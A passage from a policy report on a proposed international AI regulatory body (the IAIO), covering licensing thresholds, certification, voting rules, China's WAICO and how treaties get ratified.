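The strong version is meant to solve a free-rider problem. Suppose an uncertified country sells a cheap medical chatbot. A member that refuses it pays more for an alternative, while all the members share the benefit of putting pressure on the seller, so each would prefer that the others refuse. Under the strong version, a member that lets the chatbot in risks losing its own certificate, and with it its companies' sales in every other member country. Trager and colleagues write that this turns the usual logic "on its head to some extent", because enforcement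 becomes the default and governments that want to avoid it have to band together to change the rules.

The qualification matters because someone still has to withdraw the certificate from a member that stops enforcing the standards. If that member is a large market or a close ally, the others may look for an excuse not to, as nuclear suppliers did for India. The strong version replaces many separate import decisions with one decision about a certificate, which outsiders can monitor more easily but which could be just as hard to make.

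Trager and colleagues also warn that if a key state left, other members could abandon the import ban one after another. If the United States left and lost its certificate, the remaining members' own laws would require them to bar products built with American models. Some would probably repeal those laws instead. Each repeal would reduce the market closed to uncertified countries, which would give the remaining members less reason to keep enforcing the ban. Trager and colleagues think the arrangement might then fall back to the basic version, "if it survived at all". They also expect the strong version to need more political will at the start. Even so, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the proposal by Trager, Kreps and Harack, makes the import ban one of the standards and the export ban a possible second, which suggests that they prefer the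 strong version.

### Three licences

The IAIO's standards could let governments choose their own regulatory methods. Trager and colleagues sketch one approach, in which every certified country would have to require three licences.

| Licence for | Illustrative threshold | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | More than 10²⁴ FLOP of training | Tell the regulator in advance about the data, hardware and training method; have the risks evaluated; prevent unauthorised copying and fine-tuning |
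| AI firms | "A certain amount" of training compute, with no figure | Keep systems secure; follow guidance on sharing models; show a record of compliance |
| Data centres and their operators | More than 1,000 data-centre-quality chips | Account for every such chip bought; protect models from theft; report customers who train frontier models; refuse unlicensed firms and projects |

The licences reinforce each other. A firm that hid a training run from the regulator would still need a data centre, and any licensed one would have to turn the firm away.

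However, the two numerical thresholds do not fit together well. At the speed assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100 chips, 1,000 of them reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. An operator with 900 chips could therefore train a model above the threshold in 32 days without needing a data-centre licence. Newer chips widen the gap. *Thomson* (2026), a technical paper on AI models for national use, gives figures for Nvidia's B200 that imply 1,000 chips would take about eight days, partly because the developers used them unusually efficiently.

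Trager and colleagues suggest that a limit on a data centre's total processing speed might work better than a chip count. They also note that a developer could split one training run among several small sites. Later proposals differ widely on the smallest site to regulate. Of the eight compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the strictest would regulate clusters of 16 or more H100s, while another starts at 10¹⁸ operations a second, or roughly 1,000 H100s.

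### What a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP catches

Regulators can estimate training compute from the size of a model and the amount of text it learned from:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments a model reads. For each token, a standard model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

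6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Those are roughly the figures for Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024. It would have needed an IAIO licence, although its training compute was below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

Many newer models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and *Thomson* counts only the active ones. By that method, a model with 700 billion parameters, of which 35 billion are active, would score 3.15 × 10²⁴ on the same text. That is half the total for the 70-billion-parameter model, although the larger model has ten times as many parameters.

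The threshold was well below the frontier even in 2023. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released five months before the proposal, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified 33 public models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might be. The largest, Grok-3, was at about 460 times the IAIO threshold. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* counted at least 324 models above 10²³. Interpolating between these counts suggests that roughly 100 models were above 10²⁴ by then, and the total has grown since. Epoch AI warns that even its most confident estimates of training compute can be off by a factor of three, and its speculative ones by a factor of 30, so a regulator would need developers' own records to settle borderline cases.

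Raising the threshold would help only for a while. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 across its scenarios, and more than 200 by 2030. Its central projection assumed that the compute used in the largest training runs would grow 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold would have to rise tenfold about every 18 months to stay the same distance behind the largest runs.

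Better algorithms, by contrast, keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability, by between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year according to estimates cited by Epoch AI. The IAIO would therefore have to decide what the threshold is for. Raising it would keep the number of licences manageable and limit licensing to the most advanced models. But if the worry is a specific ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, the IAIO would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve.

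Training compute also misses some of what makes a model capable. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists ways to get frontier abilities from a model below the threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and using more computation when it answers questions. It concludes that thresholds are a useful first screen but do not govern what happens after training. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Koessler and Heim, who helped design the IAIO, defend them in much the same role, as the best current measure for choosing which general-purpose models deserve a closer look. The proposed licence is consistent with this, since passing 10²⁴ FLOP would trigger an evaluation but would not by itself stop a release. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, at least one later proposal would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP altogether.

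Trager and colleagues expected the IAIO to adjust the threshold over time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that the European Commission can already update the EU's threshold without putting a new law through the full legislative process. The IAIO, however, would have to get each new threshold into the laws of every member. Those laws could refer to "the current IAIO threshold", but some parliaments would dislike letting an outside body change their law.

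### An invented country seeks certification

Varenia is an invented country of 20 million people. It has one company that trains large models, two big data centres and a medical-device industry that sells abroad. Trager and colleagues do not set out an audit timetable, so some of the steps below are modelled on those of ICAO and FATF.

Varenia's parliament passes a law that creates the three licences and, because the IAIO uses the strong version, bans AI imports from uncertified countries. The government sets up a regulator and applies to the IAIO for certification, sending it the law, the register of licences and the data centres' records of chip purchases.

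Once the auditors find that the law meets the standard, they look at whether the regulator can enforce it, much as FATF judges results separately from legislation. They might look for powers like those of the European Commission. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The auditors would want to know whether Varenia's regulator had similar powers and had ever used them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction when it grades countries. In its section on AI agents, a country gets tier B for having specific policies, but tier A requires regulatory action.

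Varenia fails on two points. The regulator licensed the company's latest model based on the company's own documents, and nobody on the regulator's staff could check whether the model was trained on the hardware the company declared. Trager and colleagues expect regulators to be able to check this. The auditors also compare the purchase records with chipmakers' sales and find 1,400 chips at a third site, which had no licence because it had declared only 900. The IAIO refuses the certificate and gives Varenia a year to fix both problems.

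In the meantime, certified countries turn away Varenian scanners that run on the local company's model. The scanner makers could switch to a model from a certified country, which would be enough if the import rule covered only where developers trained the AI. If the rule covered every jurisdiction in the supply chain, the scanners would still be barred because their makers are in Varenia. The narrower rule would put pressure mainly on AI developers, while the broader one would punish a whole industry for the regulator's failings.

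Varenia hires engineers and asks the IAIO to lend it experts. ICAO organised similar help after its 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, when specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there. Varenia's regulator fines the undeclared data centre and brings it under licence. It also halts a training run by an unlicensed firm. The auditors return, examine how the regulator handled those cases and recommend certification. Varenia can now export its scanners to member countries, but its clinics have to stop buying cheap diagnostic software from an uncertified neighbour.

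The IAIO never tests the Varenian company's model during this process. If the regulator followed every procedure and still approved a dangerous model, Varenia could keep its certificate.

The IAIO would also have to decide what counts as a jurisdiction. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) includes Taiwan because it makes and enforces its own AI rules, and looks separately at rules in New South Wales and the Dubai International Financial Centre. The IAIO would have to decide whether a financial zone like Dubai's could earn its own certificate, or whether the whole country should lose its certificate if the zone's rules were lax.

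### Monitoring for small states, and the danger to secrets

Varenia could have avoided building most of its inspectorate by asking the IAIO to monitor its firms directly, an option Trager and colleagues would give every state. The IAIO's staff would do the technical work, while the state would keep the power to punish firms. This would save a small country the cost of creating a specialist agency and retraining its staff whenever the standards changed. It might also reassure other governments. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his agency to a lift-inspection company and said that a sign saying the owner had inspected the lift would be less credible.

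The service would create a conflict of interest, because the IAIO would certify countries partly on the quality of its own monitoring. Trager and colleagues give monitoring and certification to separate parts of the organisation, which would help. But they also suggest that certification might cost less for countries that use the service, and the service's managers would have a reason to want those countries to pass.

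Inspectors could also spread the technology they were supposed to control. An inspector who checks a frontier developer's work may learn its algorithms, data preparation methods or training settings. Hackers could steal the same information from the IAIO's computers. Trager and colleagues therefore want national regulators to act as a "firewall" between advanced firms and the international staff.

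The firewall does not protect everything, because the IAIO needs some technical knowledge just to write good standards. Suppose an American company finds a way to train models with a tenth of the usual compute. A threshold based on the old methods is now ten times too high for the same level of ability. But if the United States explains why the IAIO should lower it, competitors may learn about the breakthrough. Trager and colleagues suggest several ways round this:

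- National regulators could report how much compute a model took and how well it performed, without revealing the algorithm.
- The IAIO could copy the IAEA's rules for handling secret intelligence, which include non-disclosure agreements and private briefings for the director general.
- A state could recommend a new standard without giving the technical reason.

The last of these would ask other governments to trust the United States' advice on a rule that might also benefit American companies. Trager and colleagues concede that such advice may be less persuasive and that none of their remedies is likely to solve the problem completely.

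Keeping foreign inspectors out also means that rivals cannot see whether each other's regulators are doing their job. China and the United States would each have to take the other's regulators largely on trust. Several of the IAIO's designers, including Anka Reuel and Ranjit Lall, have since worked on a report about this problem, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025). It argues that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can verify it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the research group that published the report, notes in a post about it that countries may refuse to regulate their own companies unless they can see rivals doing the same. An ideal system would prove that each side was following the rules without exposing either side's most important secrets.

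The report discusses computing methods that can check data without exposing it. But it predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The group's overview of its international work now lists the 2023 design as prior work, and lists verification and the sharing of AI's benefits as ongoing projects. The group seems to have changed its emphasis more than given up on the design, since better verification would make a certificate more useful.

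### Central inspection and clubs

| | IAIO | Central inspection | Club of like-minded states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines firms | National regulators, or the IAIO on request | International inspectors | National regulators that trust each other |
| Response to a violation | Loss of certificate and trade | Referral to the Security Council | Whatever the members agree |
| Risk to trade secrets | Moderate | High | Lower |
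| Main weakness | Depends on regulators' honesty | Rival powers may refuse access | Outsiders may reject the rules |

Trager and colleagues reject central inspection on the IAEA model partly because of the risk of leaks and partly because the Security Council is slow and political. These are good reasons, but central inspectors would have the big advantage of seeing the companies for themselves, whereas the IAIO would rely on regulators whose governments may want those companies to win.

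A treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* falls between the two. Above a compute threshold, it would require audits of models, information security and company governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Foreign experts would have a say over individual models, which the IAIO design avoids. This foreign oversight would catch more regulatory failures, but it would be much harder for the United States or China to accept.

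Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a simpler incentive, which is to let countries have the latest AI chips only if they take part in a shared system of frontier regulation. Governments would then not have to trace AI through the supply chain of every car and scanner. But the restriction would have little effect on a country that already had enough chips or could make its own, whereas the IAIO's import ban could still hurt that country's exporters.

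A club would be quicker to set up than any of these, and its members would share secrets more readily. Trager and colleagues think non-members would see it as less legitimate and so be less likely to follow its standards. But they do not see it as a strict alternative to the IAIO. Like-minded states could add tougher rules on top of a global minimum, and the IAIO might begin with "just a few major players", as Trager, Kreps and Harack put it. It could therefore look much like a club in its first years, except that outsiders could join by meeting published standards, without waiting for an invitation. This openness would do little to help outsiders if the founders wrote the standards to suit their own companies.

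Trager and colleagues wanted states to start the process at a global summit and agree on the organisation's structure within six months. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but no government has adopted the design more than three years after the proposal.

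## What legal form, UN link and voting rules could it have?

A body that can cause a country to lose its AI trade needs rules about who belongs to it, who pays for it and who makes its decisions. It could take one of four main legal forms used by existing organisations. These differ in how quickly states could set the body up, whether it could bind them, and how much UN politics would influence its work.

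### Inside, beside or outside the UN

An organisation becomes a UN specialised agency, as ICAO and the ITU did, through an agreement that the Economic and Social Council negotiates and the General Assembly approves. No state has a veto at either stage, so the United States could not stop an AI body from becoming a specialised agency, though it could refuse to join. A specialised agency reports to the Economic and Social Council, and the General Assembly can comment on the agency's budget but not control it. The General Assembly can also let an agency ask the International Court of Justice for advisory opinions, which could help an AI body settle arguments about what its treaty means.

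The link can also bring in disputes unrelated to the agency's work. In 1946 the General Assembly approved ICAO's agreement with the UN on condition that it followed UN policy towards Spain, then under Franco's dictatorship. ICAO amended its treaty the next year so that it could comply, and Spain stopped taking part.

The IAEA is a "related organisation", with a different kind of UN agreement. It reports every year to the General Assembly and can take security matters directly to the Security Council. States still use this form for new bodies. UNCITRAL (2026), the UN's trade law commission, has been planning a centre that would be a related organisation of the UN and advise governments on disputes with foreign investors. The open questions it lists include the agreement with the UN, legal immunities, an agreement with the host country, classes of membership, the number of ratifications required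 and an interim secretariat. An AI body would face most of the same questions before it wrote any standards.

The WTO is more independent of the UN. It cooperates with the UN under a 1995 exchange of letters but has no duty to report to it. Customs territories can join the WTO as well as states, which is how Taiwan and Hong Kong are members. This could matter a great deal for AI, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. A specialised agency would almost certainly have to exclude Taiwan, and any system for tracking chips would then depend on a government with no vote in the agency.

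Neither ISO nor FATF is based on a treaty. ISO is an association under Swiss law, and FATF is an arrangement among governments. Such bodies can start work without waiting for parliaments, and they can make changes quickly. For example, FATF's members suspended Russia in February 2023 without amending anything. But such a body cannot by itself impose a duty on states under international law.

| Body | Who can join | Who pays | Who chooses the head | Security Council's role |
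|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | UN members; other states with approval | Member states, on an agreed scale | The 36-state Council | None in routine work |
| ITU | UN members; other states with approval | Member states, which choose their own level, plus companies and institutes | All member states, by election | None in routine work |
| IAEA | States that the Board recommends and the General Conference approves | Member states, plus voluntary funds | The Board, with the General Conference's approval | Receives reports of violations and can order sanctions |
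| WTO | States and customs territories, on negotiated terms | Members, by share of world trade | Members, by consensus | None |
| ISO | One national standards body per country | National bodies' fees and sales of standards | ISO's council | None |
| FATF | Governments that existing members accept | Member governments | Members, who pick a president for two years | None over FATF, but it has urged all states to follow FATF's standards |

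The proposed body would punish violations through its members' own trade laws, so it would not need the Security Council. That makes the specialised agency a better fit than the IAEA's form, which would let any of the Council's five permanent members veto enforcement. However, the body could not impose duties on states that never joined, which only the Security Council can do.

A small group of governments could start an AI body outside the UN system and seek a UN agreement once enough others had joined. The World Tourism Organization, for example, worked outside the system from 1975 and became a specialised agency in 2003.

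### What the UN's own advisers recommended

In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General asked the 39 experts of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence to study these options. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), discussed an international AI agency but did not recommend creating one at that stage. It suggested that states might need a stronger institution, with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

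The experts preferred a "light, agile structure". They proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate them. The panel and the dialogue now exist.

The experts also recommended an AI standards exchange, which would bring together standards organisations, technology companies, civil society and members of the scientific panel. The exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards for measuring AI systems, debate the quality of those standards and the processes behind them, and identify gaps. The experts counted 117 AI standards from the ITU, ISO, the IEC and the engineers' association IEEE by June 2024, up from three in 2018. Yet the standards organisations had no agreed definitions of words such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency".

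An exchange like this would not make any standard compulsory, but it could lay useful groundwork for a binding body, because a treaty that orders states to require "safe" models means little until someone defines "safe". The experts' advice against an agency carries less weight now than in 2024, because it depended on how serious the risks were and came before the OpenAI incidents of 2026. The experts served in a personal capacity and reported a majority consensus, so their advice never committed any government.

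### Who gains from each voting rule

*Voting rights in treaties* (Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love, 2024) found that most treaties give each member state one vote. The main exceptions involve regional economic organisations such as the EU, which can vote on behalf of their members.

Giving each country one vote favours small and poor countries because there are so many of them. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries had taken part in none. Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven. In a body open to all 193 UN members, those 118 countries would have a majority but fall 11 votes short of two-thirds. The rule would correct an imbalance, but it would also let countries with no frontier developers set the limits for the two or three that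 have them, and those few could refuse to join.

Under consensus, a decision passes only if no member formally objects. Every member has the same right to object, but powerful states can use it more freely, since a small state that blocks a popular decision comes under heavy pressure to give way and a large one can ignore it. In October 2020, for example, the United States alone opposed Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala's appointment as head of the WTO, and the post stayed empty until a new American administration dropped the objection the following February. If an AI body needed consensus to withdraw a certificate, a member could block the withdrawal of its own certificate unless it was excluded from the decision.

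Weighted voting gives more votes to members with more at stake. At the International Monetary Fund, votes depend mainly on each country's financial contribution, which reflects the size of its economy. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes and the biggest decisions need 85 per cent, so it can block them.

Weighting votes by computing power would produce a very lopsided organisation. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified, and China about 15 per cent. On those figures, the United States could reach a two-thirds majority alone, so other countries would have little reason to take part.

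Shipping has a more promising mix of voting rules. An amendment to SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, can be blocked if enough states object or if the objectors hold a large enough share of the world's merchant tonnage. If computing power replaced tonnage, the United States could block a new AI rule by itself but could not impose one. China could block a rule only with the help of many smaller states, so it would probably reject the formula.

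### Reserved seats for advanced states

The IAEA has an assembly of all its members, the General Conference, but leaves most important decisions to its 35-member Board. Each year the outgoing Board designates ten countries that it judges "most advanced" in nuclear technology, and a country's output of nuclear raw materials counts towards this. It also designates the most advanced member from any of the IAEA's eight regions not represented among the ten. In practice, the Board designates 13 members and the General Conference elects the other 22.

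Every Board member has one vote. If all 35 vote, an ordinary decision needs 18 votes, so the 13 designated members need five more votes to pass one. The budget needs two-thirds, or 24 votes, so any 12 members can block it. Russia and China both have designated seats, but they could not stop the Board from reporting Iran to the Security Council in September 2026.

This arrangement gives advanced states a lasting voice without control. Their position is less secure at ICAO, which reserves a group of Council seats for states of chief importance in air transport but has its Assembly elect the holders. In 2022 Russia failed to win enough votes to keep its seat. The IAEA's rule also benefits some middle-ranking countries. South Africa would not rank in a global top ten, but it has a seat as the most advanced member in Africa.

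But "most advanced" is partly a political judgement. In 1977 the Board took that African seat from apartheid South Africa and gave it to Egypt, although South Africa had the larger nuclear industry. For AI, which countries qualified would also depend on what the treaty measured. A count of frontier models would favour the United States and China. If the treaty also counted chips and the machines that make them, as the IAEA counts uranium, South Korea and the Netherlands would have strong claims. The founders would need to get the criteria right early, because boards are hard to change. IAEA members agreed in 1999 to enlarge their board to 43 seats, but 25 years later too few had accepted the amendment for it to take effect.

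Trager and colleagues want the IAIO's board to include frontier states, other states, technical experts and civil society. They also want decision-making rules that stop governments from using the organisation for political ends outside its mandate. The International Labour Organization, a UN specialised agency, already gives votes to people who do not represent governments. Each country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, and all four vote separately. An AI body that copied this would have to decide who represents civil society in countries where the government controls it.

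The split between assembly and board also affects who sets technical limits. *Article III* of the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, which belongs to a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence, would create a conference of all parties and a smaller Executive Council. The conference would elect the council's members and adopt the budget, but it would revise the treaty's annexes on the council's recommendation. If compute thresholds were in an annex, a majority of states could not lower them unless the council recommended it.

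### WAICO, the one AI organisation with a charter

China has moved faster than the countries behind the September call. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its legal form is therefore closer to that of the WTO than to that of a UN specialised agency.

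Some experts in China had recommended a slightly different path. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, called for a system centred on the UN, though it also welcomed the plan for WAICO. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is also one of the IAIO's designers.

The legal scholar Konstantinos Magliveras has gone through the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO covers only civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, training people, encouraging open-source development, and aligning members' "governance rules and technical standards". It is also supposed to promote convergence with the UN's work on AI. Magliveras reports no inspections or penalties.

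Magliveras suggests that WAICO could produce binding rules without a further treaty. That seems doubtful, because an international organisation can bind its members only as far as its charter allows, and the functions he lists are about coordinating and sharing. Of the four things an international AI body could do, WAICO has a mandate for part of the first, which is setting standards.

WAICO's standards might not carry much weight in trade law either. Any state can apply to join, but the Council has to approve the application, and that requirement could fail the openness test from the tuna dispute. WAICO would also have to be open to WTO members that are not states.

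### How WAICO would decide

WAICO has two organs, a Council of all members and a Secretariat. The Council meets in plenary once a year, elects its own chairperson and can admit observers. Decisions need a quorum of two-thirds of the members. Members must first try to reach consensus, and if they fail, a proposal passes with the votes of two-thirds of those "present and voting".

| Members | Quorum | Votes to pass if only a quorum attends | Votes to pass if everyone attends |
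|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

These figures assume that everyone present votes yes or no. With 29 members, Magliveras calculates that 13 votes would be enough, but 13 out of 20 is 65 per cent, which is less than two-thirds. His figure works if one of the 20 abstains and abstentions do not count, because 13 is just over two-thirds of 19. Some treaties do exclude abstentions. For example, the agreement that set up the Global Green Growth Institute counts only members that cast "an affirmative or a negative vote" (GGGI, 2018).

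The same point applies to Magliveras's warning that, because WAICO's agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, one member could carry a decision at a meeting of two. That could happen only if the other member abstained. The more likely problem is that two of the first three members could outvote the third on the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the scale of contributions, which the agreement leaves to the Council. Countries that ratified later would inherit those decisions.

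China's vote in WAICO counts no more than Lesotho's, but money and staff could give China much more influence. Members will pay according to their contribution class at the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, which has ten classes and a lower one for the least developed countries. WAICO can also earn revenue from projects, and it can accept money from governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's aims. China is the host and by far the largest AI power among the members, so it is the obvious source of extra funds, experts and technology.

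### Who has joined

Eight more countries followed the original 29, five of them at a ceremony in Beijing on 31 July (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards policy for European standards organisations, lists all 37 in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Sixteen are in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that they have nearly half of the world's population, though two-fifths is closer. The United States, India, Japan, Britain and every EU country are not on the list.

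SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capacity and asks whether WAICO will spread Chinese-led standards. That could happen without any binding rule, if members adopted the standards that came with Chinese training and equipment. But joining WAICO does not mean siding with China on everything. Kenya and South Africa signed the WAICO agreement in July and then signed the Norwegian and Finnish call in September.

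China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, according to *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (Xinhua, 2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO now had 38 founding members. He also promised a focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). The agreement then still needed two more ratifications to take effect.

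## How would states become bound, and would the United States and China accept it?

Whatever legal form the body took, its rules would bind a state only after several decisions, and a government could stop at any of them. Negotiators first agree on a text. Governments then sign it, which shows support and obliges them not to undermine the treaty while they decide whether to ratify it. The treaty takes effect once enough states have ratified it, and it binds only states that have done so.

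Even a treaty in force may need a domestic law to carry it out. Britain's government can ratify a treaty if Parliament does not object within 21 sitting days, but the treaty does not change British law until Parliament passes an Act. In the United States, some treaties take effect directly as law, while others need an act of Congress first. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court accepted that the country had an international duty to review the death sentences of certain Mexican prisoners, but held that the duty did not bind Texas because Congress had not passed a law to carry it out. Texas executed José Medellín that August. An AI treaty that required licences, audits and import bans would almost certainly need new legislation in every member state.

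### How many ratifications, and whose?

Negotiators decide how many states must ratify before a treaty takes effect, and sometimes which ones.

| Treaty | Condition for taking effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Ratification by 44 named states | Still not in force |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate change (1997) | 55 states, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 CO₂ emissions | In force from 2005, without the United States |
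| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Five signatories, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe | One ratification by October 2026 |

The test-ban treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, but it cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. Those states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors, so each could plausibly have built a bomb. Nine of those ratifications are still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but never ratified; India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. More than 170 countries have ratified the treaty, and it is still not in force after 30 years.

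The rule was sensible, since no nuclear power wanted to give up testing while its rivals could still test. But it gave every country on the list a veto. A treaty that named the United States and China as necessary parties would give each of them a similar veto over AI rules.

Although the test-ban treaty has not taken effect, its preparatory commission has built a network of about 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The commission cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. A preparatory AI body could likewise develop tests and train evaluators before it had any power to use them.

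Kyoto's negotiators tried to make sure that the protocol covered the main polluters without naming any of them. It could enter into force only if the industrialised countries that ratified it accounted for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36 per cent and stayed out. Russia accounted for 17 of the remaining 64 per cent, so the protocol could not reach the threshold without it. Russia ratified in November 2004, six months after agreeing terms with the EU for joining the WTO.

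A similar rule based on computing power would be difficult to set. By Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, the United States has so much computing power that any threshold above a quarter of the world total would give it a veto. At 20 per cent, the treaty could start without the United States, but not if China also stayed out, because the rest of the world has only about 10 per cent.

### The AI treaty that already exists

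In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened for signature what it describes as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Parties to the treaty would have to assess AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and give people a way to complain about harmful uses.

The treaty was not yet in force in late October 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, the treaty still needed at least four more ratifications, three of them from member states, which make up fifteen of the signatories. Ratification by Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino would be enough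 to make the treaty binding, but would add no large AI developers to those in the EU.

The convention also requires much less of states than the proposed body would. It does not cover national defence or most research and development, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. For private companies, a government can apply the treaty's provisions directly or take "other measures", and the EU declared that it would rely on its AI Act. A conference of the parties would review progress but could not restrict trade. If a treaty this modest has gained one ratification in two years, a stricter one would probably take longer, although some governments may simply regard this convention as a low priority.

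The American signature dates from the Biden administration. It has not committed its successor to much.

### Three ways for the United States to join

Under the US Constitution, the president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present consent, so 34 senators can block one when all 100 are present.

The test-ban treaty met this obstacle in 1999. Bill Clinton had been the first leader to sign it, in September 1996, and sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, held no hearings on it for two years. When Democrats demanded a vote, Republican leaders offered to hold one within two weeks, confident that they had enough votes to defeat the treaty. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect very small explosions, or that the United States could keep its warheads reliable without testing them.

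Clinton saw that he would lose and asked for a delay. Sixty-two senators signed a letter supporting one, but calling off the vote required everyone's agreement, and a few refused. On 13 October, 48 senators voted for the treaty and 51 against, with one voting "present". The treaty fell 19 votes short, and only four Republicans supported it.

The United States had stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, so the test-ban treaty would only have banned something it was no longer doing. An AI treaty would restrict a fast-growing industry that many senators regard as vital to competition with China. Doubts about verification would be at least as strong, because nobody has an equivalent for AI models of the seismic stations that detect nuclear tests.

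Congress can also approve an international agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses. It approved the North American Free Trade Agreement this way in 1993, with a Senate vote of 61 to 38, five votes short of the two-thirds a treaty needs. Congress used the same method to approve joining the WTO in 1994 and the International Labour Organization in 1934. This method would suit an AI body enforced through trade, since the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce and the import bans would need a statute anyway. However, opponents in the Senate can usually block a bill that has fewer than 60 votes, unless Congress has agreed in advance to a special procedure for trade deals.

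A US president can make some international agreements without a vote in Congress. These executive agreements are quick, but they have to rest on powers the president already has, and a successor can drop them. Barack Obama accepted the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016. Donald Trump withdrew the United States, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump withdrew again. A president could probably promise to share incident reports, or to withhold chips from certain countries under existing export law. Creating a licensing system for AI companies would almost certainly need Congress.

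China has fewer formal hurdles to ratifying a treaty than the United States. The standing committee of its legislature ratified the agreement on WAICO, China's own AI organisation, in under four months. But ratification still depends on whether the leadership wants the treaty. China signed the test ban treaty on the same day as the United States, and neither has ratified it. China has apparently held back because it does not want to be bound before the United States is.

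### What the two governments have said

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. According to the United Nations' summary of the meeting, *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*, the American speaker listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that endanger progress. Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, notes that many other speakers at the debate wanted formal controls on military AI.

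Kratsios spoke to the Council again a year later, on 23 September 2026, and his message was slightly milder. He warned against a drift towards global governance but left room for dialogue, and he said that rapid progress was no reason to pause.

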